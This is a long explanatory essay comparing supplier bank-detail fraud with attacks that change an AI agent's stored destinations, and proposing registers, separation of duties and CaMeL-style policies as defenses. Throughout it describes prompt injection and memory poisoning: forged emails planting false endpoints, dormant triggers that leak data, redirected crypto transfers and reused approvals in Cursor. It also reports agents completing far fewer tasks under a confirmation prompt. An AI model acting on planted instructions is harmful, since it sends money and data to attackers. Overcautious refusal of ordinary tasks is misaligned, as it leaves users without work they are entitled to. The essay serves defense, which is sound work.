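# Protecting an AI agent's stored destinations with controls from payment fraud prevention

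## How supplier bank-detail fraud works and what corresponds to it in an AI agent

A destination record is a stored entry that specifies where a company or an AI agent should send money, data or requests. Examples are the bank account number a company keeps for a supplier, the network address to which a program sends its orders, and a list of web domains an agent may contact. People usually enter such a record once and then rely on it for months without checking it, which makes it worth attacking. Someone who changes the record does not have to forge a payment or break into a later transaction, because the company's own staff or software will send the money, data or requests to the new destination.

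In supplier bank-detail fraud, a company typically receives an email that appears to come from a supplier and announces a new bank account. Finance departments guard against this by phoning the supplier on a number already on file, having a second person approve the change, waiting some days before paying into the new account, and looking for changes that do not fit the supplier's history. AI agents now store destination records too, and an attacker can change them by similar means. How well the same controls protect an agent depends on how closely its situation matches that of a payment office.

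### The fraud, step by step

Accounts payable is the part of a company that pays its suppliers' invoices. A clerk checks each invoice against what the company ordered and received, then pays it, normally using the bank account in the vendor master file rather than the one on the invoice. This file is the company's central list of suppliers, with their bank details and contacts. In *Protect your vendor master file from fraudsters*, the Washington State Auditor's Office (2023) notes that governments use the file both to issue purchase orders and to make payments, and that it easily becomes unwieldy because there are so many suppliers and their records change so often. Requests to change a record are therefore routine, and the fraud starts with one. Between 2021 and April 2023, governments in the state reported $6.8 million in vendor-related payment losses to the office, some of which they later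 recovered.

Criminals usually commit this fraud by email. Police call the wider crime business email compromise (BEC), in which a criminal uses a hacked or imitated email account to obtain a payment or a change of payment details. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) describes the targets as people who carry out legitimate requests to transfer funds. Many BEC attacks don't involve changing a stored record. In August 2026, Microsoft researchers found a campaign of more than a million emails in which criminals posed as company executives and told accounts-payable staff to pay invoices of nearly $50,000, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*. Such a scam needs a new deception for each payment, whereas a criminal who gets their own bank details into the vendor master file can collect several payments from one deception.

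That version begins with a request, which in Milwaukee came by email in late June, apparently from Scherrer Construction, a contractor working on a library project. In the FOX6 News story *Milwaukee recovers nearly $461K after fraud scheme targets city vendor*, the city's comptroller said that the email carried the company's signature and logo, and that the address differed from the real one only in ending in .us instead of .com. A criminal who can get into the supplier's real mailbox doesn't need to imitate the address. CBS News reported that in Baltimore a hacker wrote to city staff from a supplier's own account without the supplier knowing. Checking the sender's address carefully would have exposed the Milwaukee email but not the Baltimore one.

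Someone at the company then changes the record. No money moves yet, and nothing looks wrong. In Ocala, Florida, a senior accounting specialist received an email in September 2019 with a form asking to change the bank details for Ausley Construction, a local firm that did work for the city, and the change went through.

After that the criminal only has to wait for a genuine invoice. Ausley sent one for airport work on October 17, and Ocala paid it into the fraudulent account the next day, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Ocala lost $742,376. In Fresno, California, the criminals persuaded the city to switch a building contractor from paper checks to electronic transfers. They "at no time" submitted a false invoice, according to an official report quoted in the Washington Examiner article *California city scammed out of $600,000*. The Fresno County Grand Jury found that the city sent $324,473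 to the new account on January 30, 2020, and another $289,264 five weeks later.

The real supplier often discovers the loss. Fresno learned of the fraud when its contractor threatened to walk off the job. In Milwaukee, the contractor reported weeks later that no payment had arrived, while the city's records showed that it had paid.

Nobody caught these frauds at the moment of payment because the invoice was real, the contractor had done the work, and the amount was right. Only the account number was false, and the clerk had no particular reason to question it. Checking invoices more carefully would not have helped much. The weak point came earlier, when someone accepted a new account number, and most of the controls that finance departments use apply at that step.

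### How much money it takes

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* puts BEC losses for 2025 at $3,046,598,558, based on 24,768 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or about $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud caused larger losses. BEC losses were similar in the two previous years, at $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024.

These figures cover every kind of BEC. Two other bodies publish totals closer to the bank-detail fraud itself:

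- UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, has a category for victims who try to pay a legitimate payee and whom a criminal persuades to pay a different account. It recorded 2,305 such cases in 2025 and £41.3 million in losses, of which businesses and other organizations bore 68%. Cases have roughly halved since 2020, when there were 4,721.
- Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre counted A$166.8 million in losses to "payment redirection" in 2025, up from A$152.6 million a year earlier.

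The two trends move in opposite directions, and the categories probably do not match exactly, so they don't reliably show whether the fraud overall is growing or shrinking.

The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP) surveyed 465 corporate treasury staff in January 2026 for its *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report*. Business email compromise (BEC) had affected 74% of their organizations in 2025, most often through someone who impersonated a supplier or an executive and asked for a change to payment instructions. One respondent described a scammer who took over a key supplier's mailbox and sent bogus invoices, which passed "all approval steps". The scammer also asked for payments to go to a new bank account, and staff entered its details before the treasury department could confirm them.

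AFP also reports that 20 of every 100 attempts succeed, a high rate for a crime that finance departments have trained against for years. The figure covers all payments fraud, including forged checks, and is based on attempts that somebody noticed, so it gives only a rough idea of how often a false change of bank details succeeds.

### What an agent has in place of a clerk

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that acts for its user as well as answering questions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) lists browsing the web, retrieving information and taking actions on a user's behalf as things agents can do. The model only produces text. To do anything else it needs tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model's output calls for them, such as sending an email, looking up a supplier or placing an order. The software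 adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to choose the next step. This cycle repeats until the task is finished.

An endpoint is the network address where a program or service receives requests. Many tools work by sending a request to an endpoint, so an agent that uses outside services depends on a stored address for each one. Long-term memory is a file or database where an agent saves notes that the software supplies to it in later sessions. A note such as "this supplier now takes orders at a new address" is a destination record, even if nobody set up the memory to store destinations.

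Microsoft describes an agent of this kind that helps analysts in a finance department with supplier invoices. One tool gives it the approved vendor master file, another connects it to the mailbox for supplier correspondence, and a third sends bank details to an outside service that checks them. The agent therefore relies on two sorts of destination, the suppliers' accounts and the address of the checking service. A finance department would routinely guard the accounts, but it might well regard the address as a technical setting and leave it to whoever installed the tool.

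An attacker can reach either sort through what the agent reads. In prompt injection, text placed in that material is treated by the agent as an instruction. The attack is called memory poisoning if it leaves a false or hostile entry in long-term memory that influences later sessions. The security company Forcepoint lists a fake vendor, a fake trusted domain and a fake support contact among the things attackers would like an agent to remember. In one test reported in *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), a forged "buyer Q&A" on a product page led a shopping agent to save a false payee for future orders, much as the Ocala form led to a false bank account.

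The parts of the two situations line up as follows.

| In the payment office | In the agent |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Service that the agent uses |
| Supplier's bank details | Service's endpoint |
| Vendor master file | Configuration, long-term memory, list of approved domains |
| Accounts-payable clerk | Agent |
| Genuine invoice | Genuine task from the user |
| Email from a hacked or imitated mailbox | Email, web page or tool result containing injected text |
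| Payment into the criminal's account | Money, data or requests sent to the attacker |
| Supplier complains that no money came | A service or user reports a failure, or nobody notices anything |

The last row is where the match is poorest, and an example shows why. Suppose a company that sells tea by mail uses a purchasing agent to buy its cartons from an invented supplier, Calder Packaging. The agent reads the purchasing mailbox, watches the stock, places orders and pays invoices. It holds two destination records for Calder:

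- **A bank account.** The agent uses it once a month, to pay Calder's invoice.
- **An ordering endpoint.** The agent uses it several times a week. Each order contains quantities, agreed prices and delivery addresses, together with an access key that identifies the tea company to Calder.

An email arrives saying that Calder has changed banks. If the agent believes it and edits the record, the fraud proceeds as it did in Ocala. A genuine invoice comes in, the money goes to the criminal, and Calder eventually complains. Now suppose the email says that Calder has moved its ordering system to a new address. The next order goes to the attacker, who copies it, keeps the access key and passes the order on to Calder. The cartons arrive on time and the invoice is correct. Calder has lost nothing, so it has no reason to call, and the attacker could keep intercepting orders until the record is changed.

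### Three differences that could break the comparison

Agents can act faster than payment offices. In Ocala, about a month passed between the emailed form and the payment, and any of several people might have had second thoughts in that time. An agent can edit a record and use it within the same minute. Human staff sometimes act quickly too. Baltimore tried to pay a supplier one day after its bank details had changed. The gap also depends on how often a destination is used. Calder's bank account is used once a month, whether a person or an agent makes the payment, so a wait before the first payment would cause little disruption. The ordering endpoint may be used an hour after it changes, so a wait there could hold up an order.

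Agents also often read requests and edit records in the same process. The Washington State Auditor's Office advises that accounts-payable clerks should not be able to change supplier information in the master file, so that a deceived clerk cannot do damage unless somebody else also acts. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money to the wrong place?* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent processing the week's invoices. Text in the notes field of one invoice instructs the agent to update the supplier's bank account. The agent has permission to make that change, so it does, and no employee sees the text. A clerk who read the same words would at least know that they came from the invoice and not from a manager. A language model receives both instructions and invoices as text, and current models do not reliably distinguish between them.

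Finally, victims can sometimes recover stolen money, but they can't recover disclosed data. Milwaukee got its $460,866 back because the bank froze the funds. The bank could not have done the same for a file of residents' addresses. Agents do send out this kind of data. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack in which an emailed "workflow update" tells an office assistant with long-term memory to copy an outside address on all its client proposals and contracts. In the Calder example, the tea company could cancel its access key, but it could not take back the prices and delivery addresses. A control that works only after a record's first use is therefore much less useful when the record directs data rather than money.

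### Who has made the comparison before

Several writers have compared attacks on agents with fraud against people, though mostly in passing and mostly about money. Eftsure, which sells payment checks to finance departments, wants independent confirmation whenever anyone adds a payee or changes a payee's bank details, whether the request came from a person, an email, an invoice or an agent. It also says an agent must not be able to approve an instruction it has acted on. In September 2026, PowerDMARC, an email-security company, went further and called the pattern of prompt injection "functionally identical" to business email compromise (BEC). It wrote that the controls institutions already use against BEC "transfer directly", naming confirmation through a separate channel, approval by several people and caps on any single automated action. Both companies sell products in this area, and neither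 article tests its claim.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) considers an attacker who plants a cryptocurrency wallet address in an assistant's memory, so that the assistant treats the address as trusted when the user later asks for payment instructions. The paper recommends treating writes to memory as security-sensitive changes and requiring the user's explicit confirmation where the consequences are serious. A company that followed this advice would treat the agent's memory much like a vendor master file.

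The whole approach is also open to the objection that prompt injection works differently from scams on people. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that the most effective real attacks on agents increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving something away. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* makes the same comparison, asking what keeps even an overworked fast-food worker from handing over the cash drawer. The news site The Decoder had called an earlier version of OpenAI's comparison misleading, arguing that scams on people exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in how language models work.

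The objection is correct about the cause, and it is a good argument against any defense that relies on training the agent to be more suspicious. It is a weaker argument against the better payment controls, because those do not require the clerk to notice the deception. A phone call to the supplier's old number can stop the fraud even if the clerk believes the email, because the supplier gives the answer. The call can work whether the clerk was tired or the model confused two kinds of text, but it depends heavily on who places the call and who can edit the stored number.

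None of these works goes through the bank-account controls one by one and applies each to ordering endpoints, tool servers and approved domains. The case for doing so is a design argument based on the similarity between stored bank details and an agent's stored destinations. Evidence that a control stops fraud in payment offices supports using it in an agent only to the extent that the similarity holds for that control.

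## How attackers change the destinations an agent has stored

Unlike the entries in a vendor master file, an agent's destination records are usually scattered over several places, and different people and programs can write to each place. Often nobody has listed these places. Before a company can control changes to the records, it has to find them and work out who or what can change them.

### Where the records are and who can write to them

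| Record | What it directs | Who or what can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory entry | Anything the agent has noted, such as a supplier's new ordering endpoint | The agent, after reading almost any text; anyone with access to the memory database |
| Payee list | Money | Finance staff; the agent, if it has a tool that edits payees |
| Contact record | Messages, password resets, calls to confirm a change | Support or finance staff; the agent, if it handles such requests |
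| Tool-server configuration | Requests to outside tools | Whoever installs the tool; anyone who can edit a shared project file; in some products, the agent |
| Model provider's address | Everything the agent sends to its language model | Whoever deploys the agent; any program that can edit its settings |
| Domain allowlist | Which sites the agent may contact at all | An administrator; anyone who takes over the administrator's account |
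| Webhook | Automatic notices about events | Whoever manages the account at the service that sends them; the agent, if it can use that account |

A tool server is a program that provides tools to an agent. Its configuration entry contains either the server's address or the command that starts it. A webhook is an address to which a service automatically sends a message when something happens, such as a customer paying.

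The model provider's address is easy to overlook, but an attacker who replaced it with their own server's address could read everything the agent sends to its model, including any relevant memories, and choose the agent's next action.

Researchers have focused on the agent's memory, which an outsider can change just by sending the agent something to read. Changing the other records usually requires access to a file, an account or a database, though that access is sometimes easier to get than the owner expects.

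### How outside text ends up in memory

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The channels differ in what sets off the write and in what determines its content. Take the tea company's purchasing agent, which reads emails that claim to come from Calder Packaging:

- **Explicit instruction.** The email tells the agent to remember a new ordering endpoint, and the agent saves what it was told to save.
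- **Standing policy.** The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, tells the agent to save relevant or important information. The email only mentions the new endpoint, and the model decides that it is worth keeping.
- **Compaction.** When a session ends or grows too long, the agent condenses it into a summary and stores that. A claim that appears several times is more likely to survive. An attacker can also make the text long enough to trigger the compaction.
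- **Learned procedure.** After an unfamiliar task, the agent writes up the steps as a skill that it can reuse. If one step used a false endpoint, the skill will too.

Only the first channel requires anything that looks like a command, so a rule that the agent must ignore instructions in emails would not stop an email that contains none. A genuine notice from Calder about a new endpoint could also have the same wording as a forged one, and the agent could not then tell them apart however carefully it read them.

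The agent's software rarely makes up for this. Dash and colleagues point out that there is typically no check between the model's decision to save something and the software writing it to memory. Agents also lack a robust way to track provenance, the record of where an entry came from and who or what wrote it. After the session ends, a line from a stranger's email can look the same in memory as something the user said.

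### How often planted facts work

Dash and colleagues measured these attacks with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases. In each case, the agent does an ordinary task, such as reading a document or handling an email, and the material includes one piece of hostile content. After the session, the researchers use a separate language model to check whether the agent's memory contains that content or a paraphrase of it. They then start a new session with a related request from the user and check whether the agent's response follows the planted entry.

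The benchmark was run on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. The paper reports how often each agent stored the content, and how often it acted on content it had stored. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that succeeded at both steps.

| Planted content | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: stored and acted on | HERMES: stored | HERMES: stored and acted on |
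|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Claim repeated so that it survives compaction | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| False fact that looks like ordinary policy | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
| False account of a past success | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| False step in a learned procedure | No such channel | No such channel | 58.3% | 36.0% |

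False facts that look like ordinary policy are the closest match to a false endpoint. They give no command and state something an organization might well tell its staff, such as which address to use when logging in. HERMES stored these facts in 64.5% of cases and acted on them in 42.1% of those, or about 27% of all attempts. OpenClaw stored them in 8.3% of cases and acted on them in 5.9% of those, or about 0.5% of all attempts.

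Both agents used the same model, so a difference of more than fifty to one must come mostly from how they handle memory. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so the model sees a false entry without searching for it. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features which help an agent on long tasks also make it easier to poison.

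A few cases could change the OpenClaw figure substantially. MPBench has 600 cases of this kind. If OpenClaw faced all of them, it stored about 50 and acted on about three, so acting on three more would have doubled the rate. Even a true rate of 0.5% would be only limited reassurance against someone who sends emails in bulk, as the criminals did in the million-email invoice campaign of August 2026.

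I also wouldn't treat the 27% as the chance that any particular agent will accept a false endpoint. The category includes false claims about the user's preferences as well as false addresses, and an agent could count as having acted on an entry merely by repeating it in an answer. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers put the hostile text in a labeled block and told the agent to treat the block as untrusted. A real mailbox has no such label, so real rates could be higher. Another model might also behave quite differently. I still take from MPBench that memory design matters a great deal.

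Prompt-injection detectors are of little help here because every one that Dash and colleagues tested missed more than half of the planted content that contained no command.

### Replacing a true address

MPBench cases don't include a true record for the false one to replace, but the tea company's agent would already have Calder's real endpoint in its memory.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* illustrates its attack with an email announcing that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant stores the new address, and when the user next asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Before the attacks, the researchers had each agent process a simulated five-day work week, so its memory already contained contacts, meetings and deadlines. They then tried 16 attack scenarios on five memory systems with four language models. The agents stored the hostile content about 98%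 of the time and, on average, acted on it about 60% of the time.

Those averages cover several aims, including leaking information and getting the agent to exceed its authority, so they don't measure changed addresses alone. The lowest rates, from 28% to 63% depending on the model, came from ExpeL, a system that presents memories to the model as examples of past work rather than as facts.

### What happens to a planted entry over time

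*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracks planted content through longer periods of work. The benchmark has 155 task sequences of up to 60 sessions each, covering office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging. The attack text appears once, at the end of one tool result. A run counts as affected if the agent carries out the attacker's aim in at least one later session, when the text can reach it only through memory.

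The researchers also used a second language model to improve the attack text for each memory system. It proposed new wordings and revised them based on how they performed on separate practice tasks. The results below are for the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent's model.

| Memory system | Runs affected, original text | Runs affected, optimized text |
|---|---|---|
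| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% |

With GPT-5.4-mini and the same optimized texts, the share of affected runs was 2% on Graphiti and 85% on Memora. Storage explains little of the variation, because four of the five systems kept some form of the original text in nearly every run. Mem0, which extracts short facts from each session, kept it in 61% of runs. What the agent's software later retrieves matters more. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the attack text word for word, but its search returned only brief facts about how things were related, not the text. The choice of model also matters.

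A well-filled memory weakened the attacks. When Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 earlier conversations into memory and then mixed all four kinds of work, the attack affected none of the runs on Letta and 45% of those on Memora. Testing a company's agent with an empty memory could therefore make it look more vulnerable than it is.

Planted content can also spread, because an agent that acts on a false entry may save a note about what it did that repeats the false content. With the optimized texts, such notes appeared in 37% to 63% of the sessions in which the planted content resurfaced. Deleting the original entry may therefore leave the false destination in later notes.

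This evidence is indirect for stored payees, because the attacker in the banking tasks wants an extra $10 transfer to a particular account and leaves the agent's existing payees unchanged. An unexpected transfer might stand out on a statement, but if an attacker had changed Calder's stored account details, a payment to Calder for the usual amount on the usual day would be harder to notice.

An entry can also go unused for a long time before it does harm. In *Trojan Hippo*, Das, Piet and colleagues (2026) used one email to plant an entry that stayed dormant until the user mentioned a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. The assistant then emailed the user's message to the attacker. Across four memory designs, the attack succeeded up to 85% of the time with GPT-5-mini and up to 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it could still work after 100 ordinary sessions. The researchers automatically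 refined the attack text against each setup, so these rates apply to a persistent, well-informed attacker.

### Redirected transfers in ElizaOS

The experiment most like the Ocala fraud is in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), which studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with it managed more than $25 million at the time. ElizaOS kept its conversation history in one database, shared across users and platforms, and gave the model parts of that history as context.

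The researchers first replied to a test agent's post on X with a simple request for a small transfer, and the agent sent real cryptocurrency. Marking outside text as data, and telling the model not to obey it, stopped that attack.

It did not stop an attack through memory. On the chat platform Discord, the researchers sent the agent a message containing an invented conversation, formatted like the agent's own records. The agent answered only the harmless question at the end but saved the whole message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the funds to the attacker's address. In another test, the researchers wrote a false entry directly into an agent's database, and the agent redirected a transfer whose recipient the user had specified. Both transfers took place on test networks.

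To measure the problem more widely, Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 150 blockchain tasks and 500 attack cases. They ran the multi-step tasks on four models. One version of the system prompt told the agent to show the user the details of each transaction and to wait for explicit confirmation. Its effect on memory attacks was uneven:

- On basic blockchain tasks, where the attack text was blunt, the success rate fell from 100% to 28% with GPT-4o and from 80% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 3.7.
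- On tasks involving digital collectibles and votes in online organizations, where the text was more manipulative, the rate fell only from 78% to 60% with Claude Sonnet 3.7. With GPT-4o-mini it rose slightly, from 85% to 89%.

Some of the apparent protection came from agents that no longer completed their tasks. GPT-4o completed 22 of the 25 basic tasks under the default prompt and only 2 under the confirmation prompt, even without an attack.

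The confirmation rule was only an instruction to the model. The payment tool did not enforce it, so an agent could pay without asking. Asking does not necessarily prevent the fraud either. *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d'Oleire Uquillas's plain-language account of the study, explains that the bot would ask for permission but still use the attacker's address as the default, so a user who said yes would approve the fraud. A confirmation is useful only if the user can check the address against a source outside the poisoned memory.

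The models in this study are old, and the stronger ones resisted better, so the exact rates are out of date. The MemoryDojo results suggest that models from 2026 still have the underlying weakness.

### Attempts on real users

Microsoft (2026) found companies planting entries in the memory of other people's AI assistants. Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and identified 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies. The usual method was a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking it opened the visitor's assistant with a prewritten prompt that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

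All the companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and they wanted recommendations rather than payments. Microsoft counted only attempts, and how well these worked varied between assistants and over time. Still, an entry that marks a site as trusted is somewhat like an allowlist entry, and the same method could deliver a false endpoint. Because the prompt arrives where the user's own words would normally go, a rule to distrust web pages and emails would not catch it, and a provenance log might well record the user as the source of the entry. Free tools produce the buttons, so a company needs no particular skill to try this.

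In a more damaging case at the end of May 2026, attackers did not need to poison any memory. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions were circulating on Telegram for getting Meta's AI support assistant to add an email address to someone else's Instagram account as part of a password reset. Attackers took over accounts including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora, and two-factor authentication did not stop them, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*.

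As in Ocala, a request was enough to change a stored record. This change was worse because the record was a contact address, so a later security message would have gone to the attacker.

### Approved entries that later became dangerous

Approval protects a record only if it applies to the record's current content. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The title is the flaw's number in a public catalog of software vulnerabilities. Programmers who work together often share a project's files, and in Cursor those files could include tool-server entries. Cursor asked each user to approve a new entry once, then recognized it by name and did not check whether its content had changed.

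An attacker could therefore add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace its command. Cursor ran the new command without a warning each time the colleague opened the project. To edit the entry, the attacker needed write access to the shared project or to files on the victim's own machine, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025).

The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on July 16, 2025. Cursor's version 1.3, released on July 29, prompts the user for approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space. In their demonstration, the researchers replaced a command that ran on the victim's computer, which is more serious than redirecting a request. But the same kind of mistake happens in accounts payable. The tea company would make it by approving Calder as a supplier and then accepting any bank account that appeared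 under Calder's name.

A related Cursor flaw let anyone who could get a message to the agent change its configuration file without direct access to it. In an example described by Tenable, an attacker sends a message through the workplace chat service Slack. The agent reads it and edits its own tool-server configuration, and Cursor runs the added command before the user can reject the edit. Moving destination records from memory to a configuration file therefore adds little protection if the agent can also edit that file.

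In the last case, the domain in the record could be bought by someone new without anyone editing the record. Agentforce is a Salesforce product for building agents that work with customer data. In 2025 the security company Noma found that an outsider could hide instructions in a web form for sales inquiries, and that an agent processing the inquiry could follow them and send customer data out. Salesforce had a list of permitted domains that should have limited where data could go. One domain on the list had expired and was for sale, as Salesforce Ben reported, quoting Noma. Noma's researchers bought it for $5, according to BeyondMachines.

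The Hacker News (2025) reported that Salesforce recovered the domain and began blocking its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates the restriction to September 8, six weeks after Salesforce learned of the problem.

The domain expired and changed owners, but its allowlist entry stayed the same. Controls such as a phone call to the supplier, a second approval or a waiting period start when someone asks to change a record, and nobody had asked to change this one. The same thing can happen when a cloud provider assigns an abandoned address to a new customer, so a company also needs to check from time to time who controls the destinations it has already approved.

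## Keeping destination records where the agent cannot edit them

In most of the attacks described so far, the agent could edit a record and later rely on it. Payment offices try not to let any one employee do both. They keep the vendor master file separate from correspondence, so an email announcing a new account has no effect until someone with access to the file enters the change. Only a few people should have that access, and they should not be the people who release payments. Accountants call this separation of duties.

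### What auditors recommend and what they find

*Management of Supplier Master Files*, a 2018–19 audit by the Office of the Auditor General Western Australia, states that staff who authorize payments should not also change supplier records where possible. A small office may not have enough people for that. The LSC Office of Inspector General, which oversees a US funder of legal aid, accepts periodic review of all edits by another authorized person instead.

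Offices often fail to do this. The Office of the Auditor General Western Australia examined ten public bodies with 150,386 supplier records between them. At the City of Busselton, employees who could edit supplier records could also authorize payments to those suppliers. At the City of Gosnells, nobody had independently reviewed 44 of the 52 new or changed records that the auditors tested. At the Public Trustee, employees without authorization had created or changed 37 records.

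The audit shows how often the control is missing, but the auditors found no fraudulent transactions in their tests, so it doesn't show how much fraud the control prevents. The case for separation therefore rests more on reasoning than on measured results.

Separation of duties also tends to weaken over time. *Segregation of Duties within ERP Role-Based Access* (College Station City Internal Auditor's Office, 2024) reports that 128 users of a Texas city's business software had at least one conflicting combination of access rights. Employees had accumulated rights that their current jobs did not require. An agent could accumulate excess rights in the same way if a developer gave it a general file-editing tool months after someone else had decided that it must not edit supplier records.

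Old records need attention too. Seven of the Western Australian bodies had 79,107 active records they had not used for more than two years, over half of all the records in the audit. Richmond, Virginia, looks for suppliers it has not paid in 18 months. It deactivated 2,057 suppliers in the first five months of 2024, but it never deactivates government agencies (Richmond City Auditor's Office, 2024). Deactivation helps only if the payment software enforces it. For San Diego County Office of Audits & Advisory Services' *AP Vendor Master File*, auditors logged in to a test copy of the software and confirmed that three inactive suppliers no longer appeared as choices for a new invoice.

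### A register for the tea company's agent

The tea company could apply the same arrangement to its purchasing agent in five steps:

1. **Move destinations out of free-text memory.** The company puts each one in a register, a database table with fixed fields. The agent can see which entries exist but has no permission to edit them.
2. **Have the agent name an entry instead of an address.** The ordering tool accepts an identifier, such as "calder-orders", and a list of goods. It has no field for an address. Ordinary program code, with no language model involved, looks up the address and sends the order.
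3. **Let the agent propose changes.** If the agent reads that Calder has moved, it can add a proposal to a separate queue. Somebody or something other than the agent decides whether to accept it.
4. **Keep the history.** Each accepted change creates a new version that records its source, its date and the previous value.
5. **Retire unused entries.** The lookup code refuses an entry that the agent has not used for a set period. The company can test this as San Diego's auditors did, by trying to use a retired entry.

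Duties are easier to separate between a person and an agent than among the staff of a small office. Even a business with one employee can let only that person edit the register and give the agent a login that lacks edit rights.

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, propose that every memory entry carry its source, the users who may draw on it, its provenance and a version number. A destination needs a few more fields. The entry for Calder's ordering endpoint might look like this:

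| Field | Calder's entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | calder-orders | The agent gives this to the ordering tool |
| Supplier | Calder Packaging | Ties the address to one company |
| Address | orders.calder.example | The lookup code reads this when it sends an order |
| Permitted use | Carton orders only | Stops the agent from using the address for anything else |
| Data allowed | Quantities, agreed prices, delivery addresses | Limits what a mistaken order can disclose |
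| Size limit | 5,000 cartons per order | Limits the loss from a mistaken order |
| Source | Supply contract, March 12, 2026 | Shows where the current address came from |
| Entered by, approved by | Purchasing manager, finance manager | Shows who was responsible |
| Version and previous address | Version 2; orders-old.calder.example | Lets the company reverse a change |
| Contact for confirming changes | Phone number from the contract | Must be as hard to edit as the address |
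| Last used | December 3, 2026 | Starts the clock for retirement |
| Retire after | 60 days without an order | Suits a destination in weekly use |
| Status | Active | The lookup code refuses any other status |

Calder's bank account would have its own entry, with a longer retirement period because the agent pays into it only once a month. The access key should be kept out of both entries. The lookup code can add the key to each order, so the agent never needs to see it.

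### Where a false endpoint stops

Suppose the agent believes a forged email that says Calder has moved its ordering system. The table shows what happens to the false endpoint in each design.

| Step | Free-text memory | Register |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | The agent reads it | The agent reads it |
| The agent takes a note | It saves the new endpoint | It may save the same note, and it may propose a change |
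| Stock runs low a week later | The software retrieves the note | The software may retrieve the same note |
| The agent places an order | It fills in the attacker's address | It names "calder-orders", because the tool accepts no address |
| The order leaves | The attacker receives the order and the access key | Calder receives the order at its existing address |

The register does not prevent memory poisoning. The false note can remain in memory for months, and the agent may repeat it to a user who asks where Calder takes orders. But the note cannot redirect an order, because the ordering tool has no field for an address. This is true however persuasive the email is and whichever model the company uses.

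An attacker still has some ways around the register. If the agent also has a general tool for sending web requests, it could use that tool to send the order to the false address, so the company has to block outgoing traffic to addresses that are not in the register. It also has to keep the register out of reach of the agent's other tools, since Cursor's agent could edit its own tool-server configuration. An injected instruction could name a genuine but wrong entry, perhaps one belonging to a dishonest existing supplier, and then only the limits on use, data and size would help. Finally, whoever reviews the agent's proposal might accept it.

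### CaMeL

The register controls where destinations can come from. CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, controls the source of every value an agent handles. It uses two language models. The planning model receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The reading model processes emails, web pages and other outside text. It has no tools and can only return values, such as a date or an amount, for the program to use. The planning model does not receive those values.

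CaMeL also runs the program in its own interpreter, which tracks each value as the program uses it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes each value as having labels that record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the developer's policies. The tea company's policy might allow orders to go only to addresses from the register. If the reading model had taken the address from an email, the interpreter would refuse to send the order.

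For destination records, these policies matter more than the fixed plan. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in ordinary agent tasks. The banking part combines 16 tasks with nine attacks, for 144 pairs. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that the plan for the user's task would not normally contain, so fixing the plan in advance is usually enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan may already contain everything the attack needs. Redirecting a payment the user asked for is this kind of attack, because the attacker changes only the account.

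CaMeL let a few attacks through without its policies, but with them it blocked every attack in the runs that finished. The policies also cut the number of ordinary runs it completed by about half, to 18 of 48. Garby and colleagues attribute the drop to restrictions so strict that many of the tasks become impossible.

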